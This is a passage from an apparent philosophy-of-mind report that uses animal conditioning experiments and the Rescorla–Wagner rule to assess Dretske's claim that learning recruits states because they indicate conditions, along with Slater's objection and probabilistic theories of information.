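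Ivan Pavlov had found that a strong stimulus can also prevent learning about a weak one when the two occur together from the start, an effect called overshadowing. Kamin confirmed it by giving rats eight trials with the light and a faint noise of 50 decibels. The ratio was then 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. Rats can learn to fear a 50-decibel noise presented alone, but after this training they learned about it no faster than rats that had never heard it. With an 80-decibel noise and 16 trials, rats learned about both stimuli, with ratios of 0.05 for the light and 0.25 for the noise.

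Kamin proposed that the rats learn about the light sooner, and that this then blocks learning about the noise. To test this, he used shocks of 4 milliamps, with which rats learn very fast about either stimulus. Overshadowing disappeared, and both the light and the 50-decibel noise stopped the rats almost completely. This is fairly good evidence that the rats could hear the faint noise perfectly well, and that it had been overshadowed because they learned about the light first.

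### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a formula that makes learning depend on prediction error, the difference between the outcome an animal receives and the one it expects. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, concluded that few models in experimental psychology had been as influential, and they described its use in research on human categories and judgements of correlation, among other things. Engineers train simple artificial networks with the same rule. In roughly the notation of Navarro, in *RW1972*, it is:

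ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

- V is the associative strength of one stimulus, meaning how much of the outcome the animal expects because of it.
- ΔV is the change in V on a trial. It is zero for a stimulus that is absent.
- α is a learning rate for the stimulus, which is higher if the stimulus is more noticeable.
- β is a learning rate for the outcome. It may differ between trials with and without a shock.
- λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support. It is 1 here if a shock comes and 0 if none does.
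- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all stimuli present, so it is the animal's whole expectation.

The term in brackets is the prediction error. An unexpected shock makes it positive, so V goes up. If the rat expects a shock and none comes, the error is negative and V goes down.

The rule predicts blocking. After 16 trials the noise has a strength near 1, so when the light is added, ΣV is already near 1, the shock produces almost no error, and the light gains almost no strength. A stronger shock raises λ and restores the error. The rule also explains why order matters. If the trials with light and noise together come first, the light gains strength while the shock is still surprising, and later trials with the noise alone don't change the light's strength because the light is absent. For overshadowing, suppose α is four times as large for the light as for the noise. Both strengths start at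 zero and change with the same errors, so the light ends at 0.8 and the noise at 0.2.

To apply the rule to Rescorla's rats, we have to count the box as a stimulus, since the rat is in it whether or not the tone is on. V_B is the strength of this background, and V_T is the strength of the tone. We divide the session into two-minute periods, where p₁ is the probability of a shock in a period with the tone and p₀ is the probability in a period without it. We keep α and β fixed and assume that β is the same whether or not a shock comes.

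In a period with the tone, the expectation is V_B + V_T. The error is 1 − (V_B + V_T) if a shock comes and 0 − (V_B + V_T) if it doesn't. Weighting these by their probabilities gives the average change in the tone's strength:

αβ[p₁ − (V_B + V_T)]

Learning settles down when this average is zero, so V_B + V_T = p₁. The background is present in both kinds of period. In periods with the tone its average change is now zero as well, because it learns from the same error. In periods without the tone the average error is p₀ − V_B, and this has to be zero too. So V_B = p₀, and subtracting gives:

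V_T = p₁ − p₀

The tone's final strength is therefore its contingency, Δp. In Rescorla's group with p₁ = 0.4 and p₀ = 0.1, the background's strength ends at 0.1 and the tone's at 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. During the tone these sum to 0.4, so a shock gives an error of 0.6 and its absence gives −0.4. Shocks occur in four tones out of ten, so the errors balance, with 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.

The value of α affects only how fast the strengths reach their final values. The assumption that β is the same on trials with and without a shock matters more. If β is twice as large on trials with a shock, the same method gives final strengths of about 0.18 for the background and 0.39 for the tone. The tone's strength still ends at zero when p₁ and p₀ are equal, so the rule explains Rescorla's most striking result either way. But the exact match between strength and contingency depends on β being equal.

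An animal that follows this rule adjusts a few strengths after each event without ever calculating a probability. The strengths end up matching the contingency because of how the experimenter arranged the events. Gershman (2025), in *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, adds that, under certain assumptions, Δp is the probability that the tone is both necessary and sufficient for producing the shock. One assumption is that nothing else causes both the tone and the shock. That assumption fails in Stich's box, where one switch controls both the lamp and the food. A rat there could learn a high contingency even though the light doesn't produce the food.

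Under the rule, the total expectation during the tone ends at p₁, whatever p₀ is. If the rat's reaction depended on that total, extra shocks between tones would make no difference in the end. Gershman points out that Rescorla and Wagner avoided this problem in their simulations by showing only the tone's strength. But the tone's strength alone doesn't fit the results of an experiment that Rescorla published in 2000. After training in which the outcome was equally likely with and without the signal, animals responded about as much to the training surroundings as to the signal. When he presented the signal somewhere new, they responded more to it than to the new place alone. If the signal's strength had been zero, as the rule predicts, the signal should have added nothing.

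These animals seem to have learned something from the pairings, but the background kept it from showing. Experimenters have also increased responding to a signal after conditioning by leaving animals in the training box without the outcome. This matters for Dretske's idea of recruitment because C's control over M can apparently change on days when C never occurs, as the animal learns about the background. A full explanation of why C causes M then has to include what happened in C's absence, as well as anything C indicated.

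### Learning rates and looking back

On a rival account by Randy Gallistel and John Gibbon, animals learn how often rewards come per unit of time and how long they have to wait for them. As Gershman describes the theory, the animal estimates the rate that the background contributes, λ_B, and the additional rate that the signal contributes, λ_S. (These lambdas are rates, unlike the λ in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.) It responds to the signal when

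(λ_S + λ_B)/λ_B > β

where β is now a threshold. For the rats with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, shocks come about four times as often during the tone, so the ratio is about 4. If the tone makes no difference the ratio is 1, and a rat with a threshold above 1 ignores it.

Using a ratio solves a problem with contingency, which is that its value depends on how we divide the session. The figures 0.4 and 0.1 come from two-minute periods. If we use one-second periods, the probabilities become about 0.0033 and 0.0008, and the contingency shrinks from 0.3 to 0.0025, though nothing has changed for the rat and the ratio is still 4. Gallistel has made this objection for years, and it seems right, at least against the idea that an animal's fear equals Δp.

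The theory also explains a regularity in how quickly animals learn. The number of rewards an animal needs before it begins to respond depends on the ratio I/T, where I is the time from the food to the next signal and T is the time from the start of the signal to the food. It does not depend on either time separately. A pigeon that waits 10 seconds for food, with 50 seconds between trials, should need about as many rewards as one that waits 20 seconds, with 100 seconds between trials. Experiments with pigeons by Gibbon and colleagues in 1977 fit this pattern. A theory in which the signal and the food must occur within a fixed time of each other does not predict this pattern.

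But Gershman finds several faults in Gallistel and Gibbon's original theory. To work out the rates, an animal would have to record how long each stimulus had occurred together with every other one, and the number of these records grows with the square of the number of stimuli. Gallistel and Gibbon also assumed that the animal already knows the rates accurately, and they chose a value for the background rate that does not follow from the theory. Gershman proposes instead that the animal learns the rates from prediction errors, by a rule very close to Rescorla and Wagner's, and compares them as a ratio when deciding whether to respond. The revised theory then differs from Rescorla and Wagner's mainly in how animals use what they have learned.

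In both theories the animal learns what to expect when a signal comes. The animal might instead start from the reward and look back for its likely cause, as Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2022. Kamin had considered something similar in the 1960s. He took rats that had already learned about the noise and gave them trials combining the light, the noise and the normal shock, with an unexpected extra shock shortly after each trial. These rats did learn about the light. Kamin suggested that the surprise made them scan back over what had just happened, although he noted that it might only have made them more alert on later trials. The extra shock did not seem to work by making the punishment stronger, since rats that got it from the start of training learned no faster than usual.

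Rescorla's groups can be used to compare the forward measure of contingency, Δp, with a backward one. The natural backward measure is the probability that the tone was on given a shock, minus the probability that it was on given no shock. This is zero whenever Δp is zero, so we can't distinguish the two measures using the groups for which shock was equally likely with and without the tone. For the rats that got shocks only during tones, the backward measure is about 0.87 when the probability of shock during the tone was 0.4 and about 0.82 when it was 0.1, while Δp is 0.4 and 0.1. Rescorla found clearly more fear at 0.4, which such a small difference in the backward measure doesn't easily explain.

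An animal that learns what proportion of shocks come during a tone could still work out the probability of a shock given the tone, if it also took into account how common tones and shocks are. When that probability was 0.4, every shock came during a tone, shocks came in 8 per cent of the periods and tones in 20 per cent, so the calculation gives 1 × 0.08/0.20 = 0.4. The rats' behaviour therefore rules out only the simplest backward measure, which is the proportion of shocks that come during a tone, used on its own.

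### Tastes, lights and illness

John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed in 1966 that what an animal learns depends on more than the statistics of training and the noticeability of the signals, the factors that determine learning in all these theories. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes how they let thirsty rats lick a spout that gave saccharin-flavored water and also set off a light and a noise. They then made some of the rats ill, with lithium or radiation, and shocked the feet of others. When they tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, and the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise.

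In Garcia and Koelling's experiment, each rat experienced the taste together with the light and noise, so these signals were equally correlated with what followed. Rats nevertheless learned more about the taste when illness followed, and more about the light and noise when shock followed. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce this reversal, because one of its learning rates, α, depends only on the signal and the other, β, only on the outcome. If tastes had a higher α, rats would learn more about the taste whether illness or shock followed. To fit the result, the rule would need a separate learning rate for each combination of signal and outcome.

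The original experiment had no control groups, and critics suggested that illness might just make rats wary of tastes for a while, and shock make them wary of lights and noises. Domjan and Miller found that this does happen but wears off within hours. They then gave six groups of rats a single training trial. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or a saccharin taste, then got lithium to make it ill, a shock, or a harmless injection of salt water. A day later, the rats that had been ill got a shock and the shocked rats got lithium, so all of them had experienced both illness and shock. In a test on the sixth day, the rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before shock and a taste that had come before illness, but showed no measurable learning about a light before illness or a taste before shock.

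A rat that falls ill after tasting saccharin and seeing a flash has two internal states, one for each stimulus. Each may indicate its own stimulus perfectly, and both have the same statistical relation to the illness. Yet only the taste state gains control over drinking, probably because rats evolved to learn more readily about tastes when they are ill. This is a problem for both Dretske and his critics. Dretske wanted to keep evolution out of the explanation of an individual's learned behaviour, but here it seems to be part of why training recruited the taste state rather than the other. He can still say that neither state would have gained control without the training.

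### Superstitious pigeons

In 1957, W. H. Morse and B. F. Skinner used a light that had no programmed relation to food. Cuellar (1972) describes their procedure in *Some Discriminative Functions of an Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement*. A pigeon pecked an orange disc, and food became available at irregular times, every 30 minutes on average. Once an hour, the disc turned blue for four minutes. Even so, some birds came to peck consistently faster when the disc was blue, and others much more slowly. Morse and Skinner called these effects positive and negative superstitions.

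Morse and Skinner argued that a stimulus can gain control if it happens to be there when an animal gets a reward, "even though its presence at reinforcement is adventitious" (quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41*, 2024). The schedule made such accidents likely. With food every 30 minutes on average, a four-minute blue period would include food only about once in seven or eight times. After ten hours, one bird might have had food in the blue light three times and another not at all. The experimenters programmed a contingency of zero, but the contingency a particular bird experienced could easily be well above or below zero. Very few coincidences may be enough, since Cuellar cites one experimenter who established superstitious behaviour with three rewards and another who did so with one.

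Cuellar repeated the experiment with two pigeons. Food came about once a minute, and a red light appeared for 30 seconds or a minute at irregular intervals. Each bird pecked faster in the red light at some times and more slowly at others. The effect was fairly stable in one bird and kept changing direction in the other. Cuellar thought that chance runs of food in the red light caused the faster pecking. He suggested that the birds pecked more slowly because they had hesitated when the light changed and were rewarded by food that happened to follow. Two birds are a small sample, but the changes of direction are what we would expect if each pigeon was learning from coincidences, which would not consistently push its pecking in one direction.

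### Indicators that fail and accidents that succeed

An account of recruitment has to accommodate Kamin's blocking result. The rat had an internal state that occurred when the light came on, and a shock followed the light every time, but the state gained almost no control over the rat's behavior. Dretske could compare the rat to an engineer whose furnace already has a working thermostat, and who therefore has no reason to wire in another metal strip, however well it indicates the temperature. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that a state that indicates F, even when F always precedes the outcome, is recruited only if it adds to what the animal's other states already predict.

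The account also has to allow for the superstitious pigeons. The state the blue light triggered presumably indicated the blue light, so premise 4 could still be true of it. But it did not indicate that food was more likely, because food was no more likely. If Dretske held that C has to indicate a condition in which the movement really makes reward more likely, these pigeons would be a counterexample. A critic who appeals to the statistics of training also has to mean the sequence of events each bird experienced, not the probabilities the experimenter programmed.

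Rescorla, Kamin, and Morse and Skinner all varied what came with or after a stimulus, but not how well the animal detected it, and premise 4 concerns the link between C and F. In the earlier example of the dim lamp and stray reflections, C occurs on 18 of 20 lit trials and 8 of 80 dark ones, and pressing brings food only in the light. If the rat presses on every trial, food comes on 18 of the 26 trials with C and on 2 of the 74 without it. The Rescorla–Wagner rule applies to whatever occurs in the rat, so with equal learning rates C's final strength is 18/26 − 2/74, or about 0.67, compared with 1 if C occurred on every lit trial and no dark ones. By this rule, a state that often occurs in the dark can still gain considerable control over pressing.

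## The objection that discrimination can be learned without indication

On Dretske's view, an internal state C that often occurs in the dark does not indicate the light, just as a doorbell that squirrels sometimes ring does not indicate a visitor. But under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, such a state can still gain control over a rat's pressing, so it seems that the rat could learn a discriminative response without indication.

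Carol Slater developed an objection of this kind in her 1990 doctoral dissertation. One chapter sets out the argument, centring on Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986) and also discussing his *Machines and the Mental* (1985). Her 1994 article in *Mind and Language*, *Discrimination without Indication: Why Dretske Can't Lean on Learning*, cites *Explaining Behavior* and Dretske's 1990 replies to its reviewers, according to PhilArchive. If Slater's argument is sound, it also casts doubt on premise 4, the claim that training gave C control over pressing because C indicated the light.

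Dretske wanted natural signs to be independent of anyone who might read them. A river that flows north means that the land slopes down to the north, whether or not anybody has seen the river. He hoped to build an account of belief out of such relations without assuming any minds at the start. Slater asked how dependable a sign has to be. Applied to learning, her argument runs roughly as follows:

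1. Dretske explains learning by the fact that one event is a natural sign of another.
2. One event is a natural sign of another only if events of the first kind are reliable signs of events of the second kind.
3. If "reliable" means "never wrong", most of the signs that animals learn from are not natural signs.
4. If it means "reliable enough", how much is enough depends on somebody's interests and beliefs, so natural signs are not independent of minds.
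5. If it means "reliable to whatever degree produces learning", explaining learning by natural signs is circular.
6. So natural signs cannot give Dretske the mind-independent explanation of learning that he wants.

Step 2 takes some interpretation, because Dretske said that by natural signs he always meant particular events, such as this track or those clouds. A particular event happens only once, so it can't be reliable or unreliable. Slater therefore takes him to mean that a particular ring of the bell means a visitor only if rings in general go with visitors. This seems right, because Dretske's 1988 definition of indication requires something that explains why a correlation persists, and a single ring can't form a correlation.

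### Signs that are never wrong

Dretske's 1981 standard for information requires the condition to be certain given the sign. Dark clouds and smoke, two of his own examples of natural signs, would not meet this standard, because dark clouds sometimes pass over without rain and there can be smoke without fire. Slater concludes that the standard is too strict for Dretske's purposes. This is a fair criticism of the 1986 paper, which describes natural signs as more or less reliable.

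Dretske could answer this objection with his later view. As Ludwig reads it, the condition has to be certain only given the sign and some fixed background conditions, so smoke can indicate fire wherever nobody uses a smoke machine. But this answer depends on which conditions count as background. Suppose a rat's C sometimes occurs in the dark because of stray reflections. If the absence of reflections is a background condition, C is a perfect sign of the light. If the background is the box as it was during training, reflections included, C is not a perfect sign. With enough background conditions, we could turn almost any weak correlation into a certainty. Dretske's squirrel example suggests that he would count what actually happens in the neighbourhood, and by that standard the reflections prevent C from indicating the light.

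Slater also thinks that certainty is too weak a standard, because a pregnancy test that often misses pregnancies is unreliable even if every woman who tests positive is pregnant. Dretske had already held that he could know from the ringing that someone was at his door even if the bell sometimes failed to ring, as long as it never rang when nobody was there. I side with Dretske about the positive result, which is excellent evidence of pregnancy. But an animal that learns a discriminative response also has to withhold the response when the stimulus is absent, and for that it matters how often C fails to occur in the light.

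The same point applies to learning in general. Suppose we sort trials by whether a sign occurred and whether the condition held. This gives a table with four cells:

| | Condition holds | Condition does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Sign occurs | a | b |
| Sign does not occur | c | d |

Dretske's informational relation requires cell b, the cases where the sign occurs without the condition, to be empty. It places no limit on cell c, the cases where the condition occurs without the sign. Conditioning depends on all four cells, so Slater argues that the correlation that produces learning cannot be the relation Dretske defined in 1981.

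Slater's evidence is Rescorla's work with rats, but she misdescribes it. She says that every tone came with a shock for two groups of rats, and that the group that also got shocks without the tone did not learn to fear it. In Rescorla's 1968 experiment, the probability of a shock during a tone was never higher than 0.4. Slater cites a review that Rescorla published the following year and a textbook discussion, and the claim that every tone came with a shock may come from a simplified account of the result.

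The difference matters because Slater says that learning fails if the shock sometimes comes without the tone. Rescorla's rats became gradually less afraid as shocks between tones became more frequent. If shock were certain during the tone and had a probability of 0.4 without it, the Rescorla–Wagner rule would give the tone a final strength of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the rats should still learn to fear it. They would fail to learn only if shock were also certain without the tone.

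Corrected in this way, Rescorla's experiment is better evidence for step 3 than the version Slater describes. Some of Rescorla's rats came to fear a tone that came with a shock only one time in ten. That tone was not a natural sign of shock on the strict standard, so learning does not require a perfect sign. If every tone came with a shock but extra shocks occurred between tones, the tone would meet the strict standard, yet the rats should still learn less than they would without the extra shocks. How much an animal learns therefore depends on more than whether the tone is a perfect sign of shock.

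### Pigeons at the door

Dretske could relax the standard and require only that a natural sign be reliable enough. Slater replies with a story about a retired Skinnerian, a psychologist of Skinner's school, who trains pigeons to push doorbells. As the number of trained pigeons in the neighbourhood grows, a ringing bell becomes a less reliable sign of a visitor. At what point does it stop being a natural sign of one?

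Slater answers that this depends on who is listening. Suppose a listener badly wants a mascara refill and believes that only travelling Avon sellers have it. She may put up with many pigeons to avoid missing a seller. The bell may then count as a natural sign of visitors for her but not for someone else. It may stop being one when she finds a better source of information, such as looking through the curtains whenever she hears a footstep. If natural signs depend on wants and beliefs like this, Dretske cannot use them to explain where wants and beliefs come from.

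Suppose that going to the door takes one unit of effort, and that a visit is worth 20 units to Slater but only 2 to her neighbour. Slater should answer if more than one ring in 20 comes from a person, and her neighbour only if more than one in two does. If people are now responsible for one ring in ten, Slater should answer and her neighbour should stay put, even if they agree completely about the proportion. Their interests settle when a sign is worth acting on, but it doesn't follow that the connection between bell and visitor depends on anybody's interests.

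So Dretske could replace the cut-off with degrees of reliability. Training would then have given C its control because C was highly correlated with the light. *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa 1994) describes Dan Lloyd's theory of representation as one built on correlation. I think this reply answers the objection from the pigeons, but it gives up the all-or-nothing relation that Dretske defined.

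A boundary can also be blurred for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests. Stich imagines birds that live all across a state and learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul. At one end of the state there are also many viceroys, harmless butterflies that look just like monarchs. Their numbers fall steadily until, at the other end, there are none. Where there are no viceroys, the bird's C indicates monarchs. Where viceroys are common, it indicates only that a monarch or a viceroy is present. Stich can find no principled place to draw the line between the two cases. In the middle of the state, the claim that C would not have occurred without a monarch is neither clearly true nor clearly false. That is awkward for Dretske, but the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't make indication depend on minds.

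But even degrees of reliability may depend on an observer. Slater quotes the psychologist John Staddon, who complained that whether something is predictable depends on what the observer knows, whereas closeness in time is a plain fact about two events. In the doorbell example, people may cause one ring in ten overall but nine in ten after dark, when the pigeons are asleep, so an observer who keeps track of the time will get a different figure from one who doesn't.

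This difficulty is less serious for a rat than for a person making a list. On each trial, C either occurs or doesn't, and food either follows a press or doesn't. If the rat has no state that responds to the time of day, its learning can't sort the trials by time of day. Its internal states therefore determine which proportions can affect it, and an experimenter can work out those proportions without asking what anybody knows or wants. The rat does need an interest in food, but Dretske had already explained that interest as a tendency of certain connections to grow stronger when food follows, which doesn't presuppose that the rat believes anything.

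Slater raises another problem with relaxing the standard. Dretske had argued that whether something is a law depends on how we describe the things involved. Suppose every animal with a heart also has kidneys. If it is a law that hearts do something, it need not be a law that kidneys do it. Beliefs depend on description in a similar way, since a person can believe something about hearts and nothing about kidneys. Dretske hoped that beliefs would get some of this feature from signs that rest on laws. Local correlations lack it, because whatever correlates with having a heart correlates equally well with having kidneys. This is a real loss for his theory of meaning. It has much less bearing on whether C's relation to the light explains the rat's learning, since a correlation can affect what a rat learns however we describe the correlated things.

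### Defining signs by what animals learn

The remaining possibility is to say that one event is a natural sign of another whenever the correlation between them is the kind that establishes and maintains a learned association. Slater objects that this is circular, because Dretske uses natural signs to explain learning. If "C was a sign of the light" means only that C was related to the light in whatever way produces learning, it doesn't explain why the rat learned, just as saying that a pill has the power to make people sleepy doesn't explain why it made someone sleepy.

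I think Slater is right about the definition, but there is an easy way to avoid the circle. A chemist can find out which substance in the pill makes people sleepy and describe it without mentioning sleep. Psychologists have done something similar for learning with contingency, which we can calculate even for events that no animal has ever learned about. If experiments show that contingency affects learning, an explanation that cites contingency isn't circular, even though we needed experiments on learning to find it. The same holds for a ratio of rates or any other measure that fits the data better.

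But this saves Dretske's account only if he accepts that contingency, or something like it, explains the learning. He could still call that relation indication, but the word would then mean a relation that comes in degrees, depends on all four cells of the contingency table, and can hold even when the sign is often wrong. By those standards, a bell that pigeons sometimes ring could still indicate a visitor.

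Slater has two further objections to defining signs by learning. First, "learns that" behaves like "believes that". Someone can learn one mathematical truth without learning another that is equivalent to it, so a definition that used "learns that" would bring in the feature of belief that Dretske wanted to explain. Second, learning in the everyday sense doesn't guarantee that the learner's states match the world, because people can learn things that are false. In her example, Mary Jane learns from experience that men are dangerous, whether or not they are.

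The first of these seems avoidable. Dretske doesn't need to say that the rat learned *that* the light was on. He needs only a change in what C causes, and an experimenter can describe this without a "that" clause. The second is more serious, because in *Misrepresentation* Dretske did treat learning as if it always followed real signs. In the case he had in mind, as Richardson summarises it, an animal already avoids something when it meets one stimulus, and comes to avoid it on meeting another because the two stimuli regularly occur together. Dretske added that, by hypothesis, any new stimulus that gains control this way is a natural sign of the same outside condition.

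Slater replies that real animals are not such perfect learners. They learn to avoid a harmless food because it tasted unfamiliar. After something painful, they attack the next provocative-looking object and ignore things that might have caused the pain. They keep avoiding a stimulus long after it has stopped predicting anything bad. The objection matters most for Dretske's account of how a state can misrepresent, because that account needs learning to follow real signs.

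The taste aversions that Domjan and Miller produced help show how much these mistakes count against premise 4. Lithium, not saccharin, made their rats ill, so the taste of saccharin was no sign of illness in Dretske's sense. But the rats' internal state may have indicated the taste itself, and premise 4, applied to these rats, requires only that. The same question about premise 4 arises for nearly all of Slater's evidence, including Rescorla's rats.

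### Two links, one result

Dretske's works differ about which connection is supposed to explain learning. In *Machines and the Mental*, he said that the correlation between a ringing bell and someone's being at the door changes how a nervous system treats its internal sign of the bell. The bell and the visitor are both outside the head, as are the regularly paired stimuli in *Misrepresentation*. Slater's evidence about tones and shocks bears directly on claims of this kind. In *Explaining Behavior*, the connection that matters is between the internal state C and F, which in the rat's case is the light.

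This gives Dretske his best reply. In the box that Lockery and Stich describe, C may strictly indicate the light even though the light makes food only probable. Rescorla's results therefore don't show that his rats lacked an indicator of the tone. Likewise, Slater's step 3 doesn't refute premise 4 if that premise concerns only the relation between the lamp and C.

Whether training recruited C *because* it indicated the light is another matter. To see how the two links combine, let a be the probability that the light is on when C occurs and b the probability that it is on when C does not occur. (These are not the cells of the earlier table.) Let r be the probability that a press brings food in the light and s the same probability in the dark. Suppose the rat presses once on every trial. Since C can't tell rewarded flashes from unrewarded ones, the probability of food depends on C only through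 the light:

- Probability of food when C occurs: ar + (1 − a)s
- Probability of food when C does not occur: br + (1 − b)s
- Difference: (a − b)(r − s)

The contingency of food on C thus equals the contingency of light on C multiplied by the contingency of food on light. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with equal learning rates for food and no food, this product is also the final strength of C. For example, suppose three imaginary rats each have 50 trials with the light on and 50 with it off, and presses in the dark never bring food.

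| Rat's situation | C in the light | C in the dark | Presses in the light that bring food | Probability of light given C | Final strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good eyes, unreliable dispenser | 50 | 0 | 4 in 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Stray reflections, reliable dispenser | 45 | 5 | all | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Missed flashes, reliable dispenser | 10 | 0 | all | 1.00 | 0.56 |

In the rat with good eyes, C never occurs without the light. In the rat troubled by reflections, one in ten occurrences of C happens without the light, so by the squirrel standard C doesn't indicate the light at all. The rule still gives C the same strength in both rats. In the rat that misses most flashes, C never occurs without the light, but it ends up weaker than in the rat troubled by reflections. If real rats learn in roughly this way, strict indication does not determine how much control a state gains.

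These are calculations from a rule with known failures, but an experimenter could test them by dimming the lamp or adding reflections while keeping the reward rule the same. To save strict indication, the results would have to show C's control over pressing falling sharply as soon as C made its first error. It's hard to see how the rat's learning mechanism could produce that drop, since it has no separate record of whether the light was on. An unrewarded press during C has the same effect on learning whether a reflection triggered C or the dispenser jammed.

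Dretske could try to argue that C is never wrong because it indicates a broader condition. In Stich's example, the birds that encounter many viceroys have a C that indicates a monarch or a viceroy. Similarly, the C that reflections sometimes set off is a perfect sign that there is either a light or a reflection. The uncertainty would then lie in the connection between this broader condition and food. The numbers of rewarded presses with and without C stay the same, so its strength is still 0.80.

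This reply works for reflections, but it makes strict indication rather easy to achieve. Whenever something outside the rat sets off C at the wrong moment, we can widen the condition until C counts as an infallible sign of it, and the rat's learning is the same however we describe the condition. The reply also fails if C sometimes occurs because a nerve cell fires at random in the dark, since no condition outside the rat covers those cases. And Dretske probably did not want the rat's C to represent "light or reflection".

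Dretske could instead say that C must indicate the fact that matters to the rat, namely that a press will now bring food. Stich lists this among the things C indicates in his box, where a press in the light always brings food. That would explain why connecting C to pressing is useful. But in a box with an unreliable dispenser, C does not strictly indicate that fact. Dretske can keep strict indication in such a box by choosing the light as F, but then his explanation of learning also needs the connection between light and food, which is not part of what C indicates.

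The rat's relation to the light still matters, because the product is zero whenever a and b are equal. The formula supports a weaker version of premise 4, namely that C gained control partly because the light was more likely when C occurred than when it didn't.

Even in the rats that have it, strict indication puts more into the explanation than the learning needed. Suppose a lift's alarm goes off above 600 kilograms and the passengers weigh 612. Their weighing 612 explains the alarm in a way, but 605 would have set it off too, so the better explanation is that they weighed more than 600. Likewise, a well-lit rat may have learned with a C that was never wrong, but a C that was nearly always right would have served it almost as well. Dretske could answer that C's dependence on the light ordinarily produces the high contingency. That may well be true, but it is a claim about why the statistics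 were as they were, and it doesn't require that C be incapable of error.

Dretske replied to Slater and another critic, Manuel García-Carpintero, in *Mind and Language* in 1994. Andrew Melnyk objected that Dretske's account of reasons could not explain behaviour that a creature had never produced before, and Dretske denied this in *How Reasons Explain Behaviour* (1996).

Paul Noordhof published a criticism in the same issue of the journal. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Noordhof took Dretske to accept that the mere association between an indicator and what it indicates is causally relevant to recruitment. If Dretske did accept this, he could answer Slater's point about partial reinforcement, because an imperfect association can still affect what an animal learns. But he would then need another reason to say that C gained control because it indicated the light, since the association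 alone might explain that control.

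## Whether a weaker, probabilistic kind of indication is enough

Dretske could keep premise 4 by adopting a weaker account of indication, on which a state carries information about a condition if the condition is more probable when the state occurs than when it doesn't. Training would then have given C control over pressing because the light was more likely to be on when C occurred. This could be true even if stray reflections sometimes triggered C when the light was off.

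Philosophers moved towards this view mainly because so few signs meet Dretske's 1981 standard of certainty. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, wondered in 1992 whether any message with interesting content would ever meet it. Dretske's own account of recruitment may not need certainty. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, describes an internal state that occurs when a cow is present and sometimes when a horse is. Strictly, the state indicates only that there is a cow or a horse. Suppose that fetching a milking stool when the state occurs brings a reward only if the animal is a cow. Reinforcement then connects the state to fetching the stool, and on Rupert's reading of Dretske the state comes to represent cows, even though it does not guarantee that a cow is present. Fetching the stool was rewarded because of the state's relation to cows, imperfect as it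 was, rather than its perfect relation to cows-or-horses.

### Measuring a rise in probability

The simplest version of the weaker relation comes from Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*. In this report's letters, C carries information about F if

p(F | C) > p(F | not C)

Spots carry information about measles because patients with spots are more likely to have measles than patients without them. This is true even though mumps occasionally produces spots too.

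The difference between the two probabilities is the contingency of F on C, so this definition requires only that the contingency be positive. Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015) agrees that positive information amounts to a positive correlation, which it notes psychologists often call contingency. Dretske's critics can therefore accept that C carried information of this kind without changing their position.

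Scarantino uses a distinction from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap to separate how probable the condition is once the sign has occurred from how much the sign changed that probability. Dretske's 1981 definition combined the two by requiring the sign to raise the probability to 1. The probabilistic theories require only that the sign raise it.

Scarantino measures the change with the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

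information = log₂ [p(F | C) / p(F)]

Suppose the probability of the light is 0.1 before we know whether C has occurred, and 0.6 once we know that it has. The ratio is 6, so C carries log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information about the light. If C left the probability at 0.1, the result would be 0 bits, and if C lowered it to 0.05, the result would be −1 bit.

A rise from 0.01 to 0.06 also gives about 2.6 bits, although the light would still be off 94 times in 100 when C occurred. Scarantino therefore thinks a full description of a signal must include the final probability as well as the change.

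The number of bits a state carries doesn't determine how much control it will gain in training. Two of the imaginary rats from the discussion of Slater show this. Both have reliable dispensers, and the light is on for half the trials. In the rat troubled by reflections, the probability of light given C is 0.9, so C carries log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. In the rat that misses most flashes, C never occurs without the light, so it carries log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. But the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives C a final strength of 0.80 in the first rat and only 0.56 in the second. The formula for bits covers only the trials on which C occurs, and the second rat's C is usually absent when the light is on.

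An average over all the trials, including those without C, does better. Mutual information, from Claude Shannon's communication theory, is one such average. It is about 0.53 bits for the rat with reflections and 0.11 for the rat that misses flashes, which puts the two rats in the same order as the learning rule does. But we can calculate it from the frequencies alone, so it is still a measure of correlation in the sense Dretske's critics mean.

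### What each theory adds

Weakened indication must meet some further requirement if it is to differ from correlation. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, compares the requirements of three theories. Ruth Millikan's, the first, appears in her books of 2000 and 2004. She requires a reason why the correlation persists, such as a causal link between sign and condition. The correlation may hold only in some region or for some period, but it must be strong enough to have influenced how animals use the sign, through learning or natural selection. It is not entirely clear that she requires a rise in probability, because she discusses only how strong the correlation must be. Stegmann suggests that adding this requirement would fit her aims.

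Nicholas Shea's 2007 definition requires a rise in probability that holds within some region or period and for a common natural reason, but no animal need ever have used it. Scarantino and Piccinini don't require a common reason, though their informal statements mention "reliable" correlations, meaning those that would hold in some range of future and hypothetical circumstances. Scarantino later dropped the appeal to reliability.

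The theories also disagree about false alarms, such as a C that a reflection sets off in the dark:

| Theory | Requirements besides a rise in probability | What a false alarm carries |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan (2000, 2004) | A reason for the correlation, a region or period, and an influence on how animals use the sign | No information about the absent condition |
| Shea (2007) | A common natural reason, and a region or period | Apparently, the false information that the condition holds |
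| Scarantino and Piccinini | Informally, a correlation that would hold in other circumstances | The information that the condition is probable |
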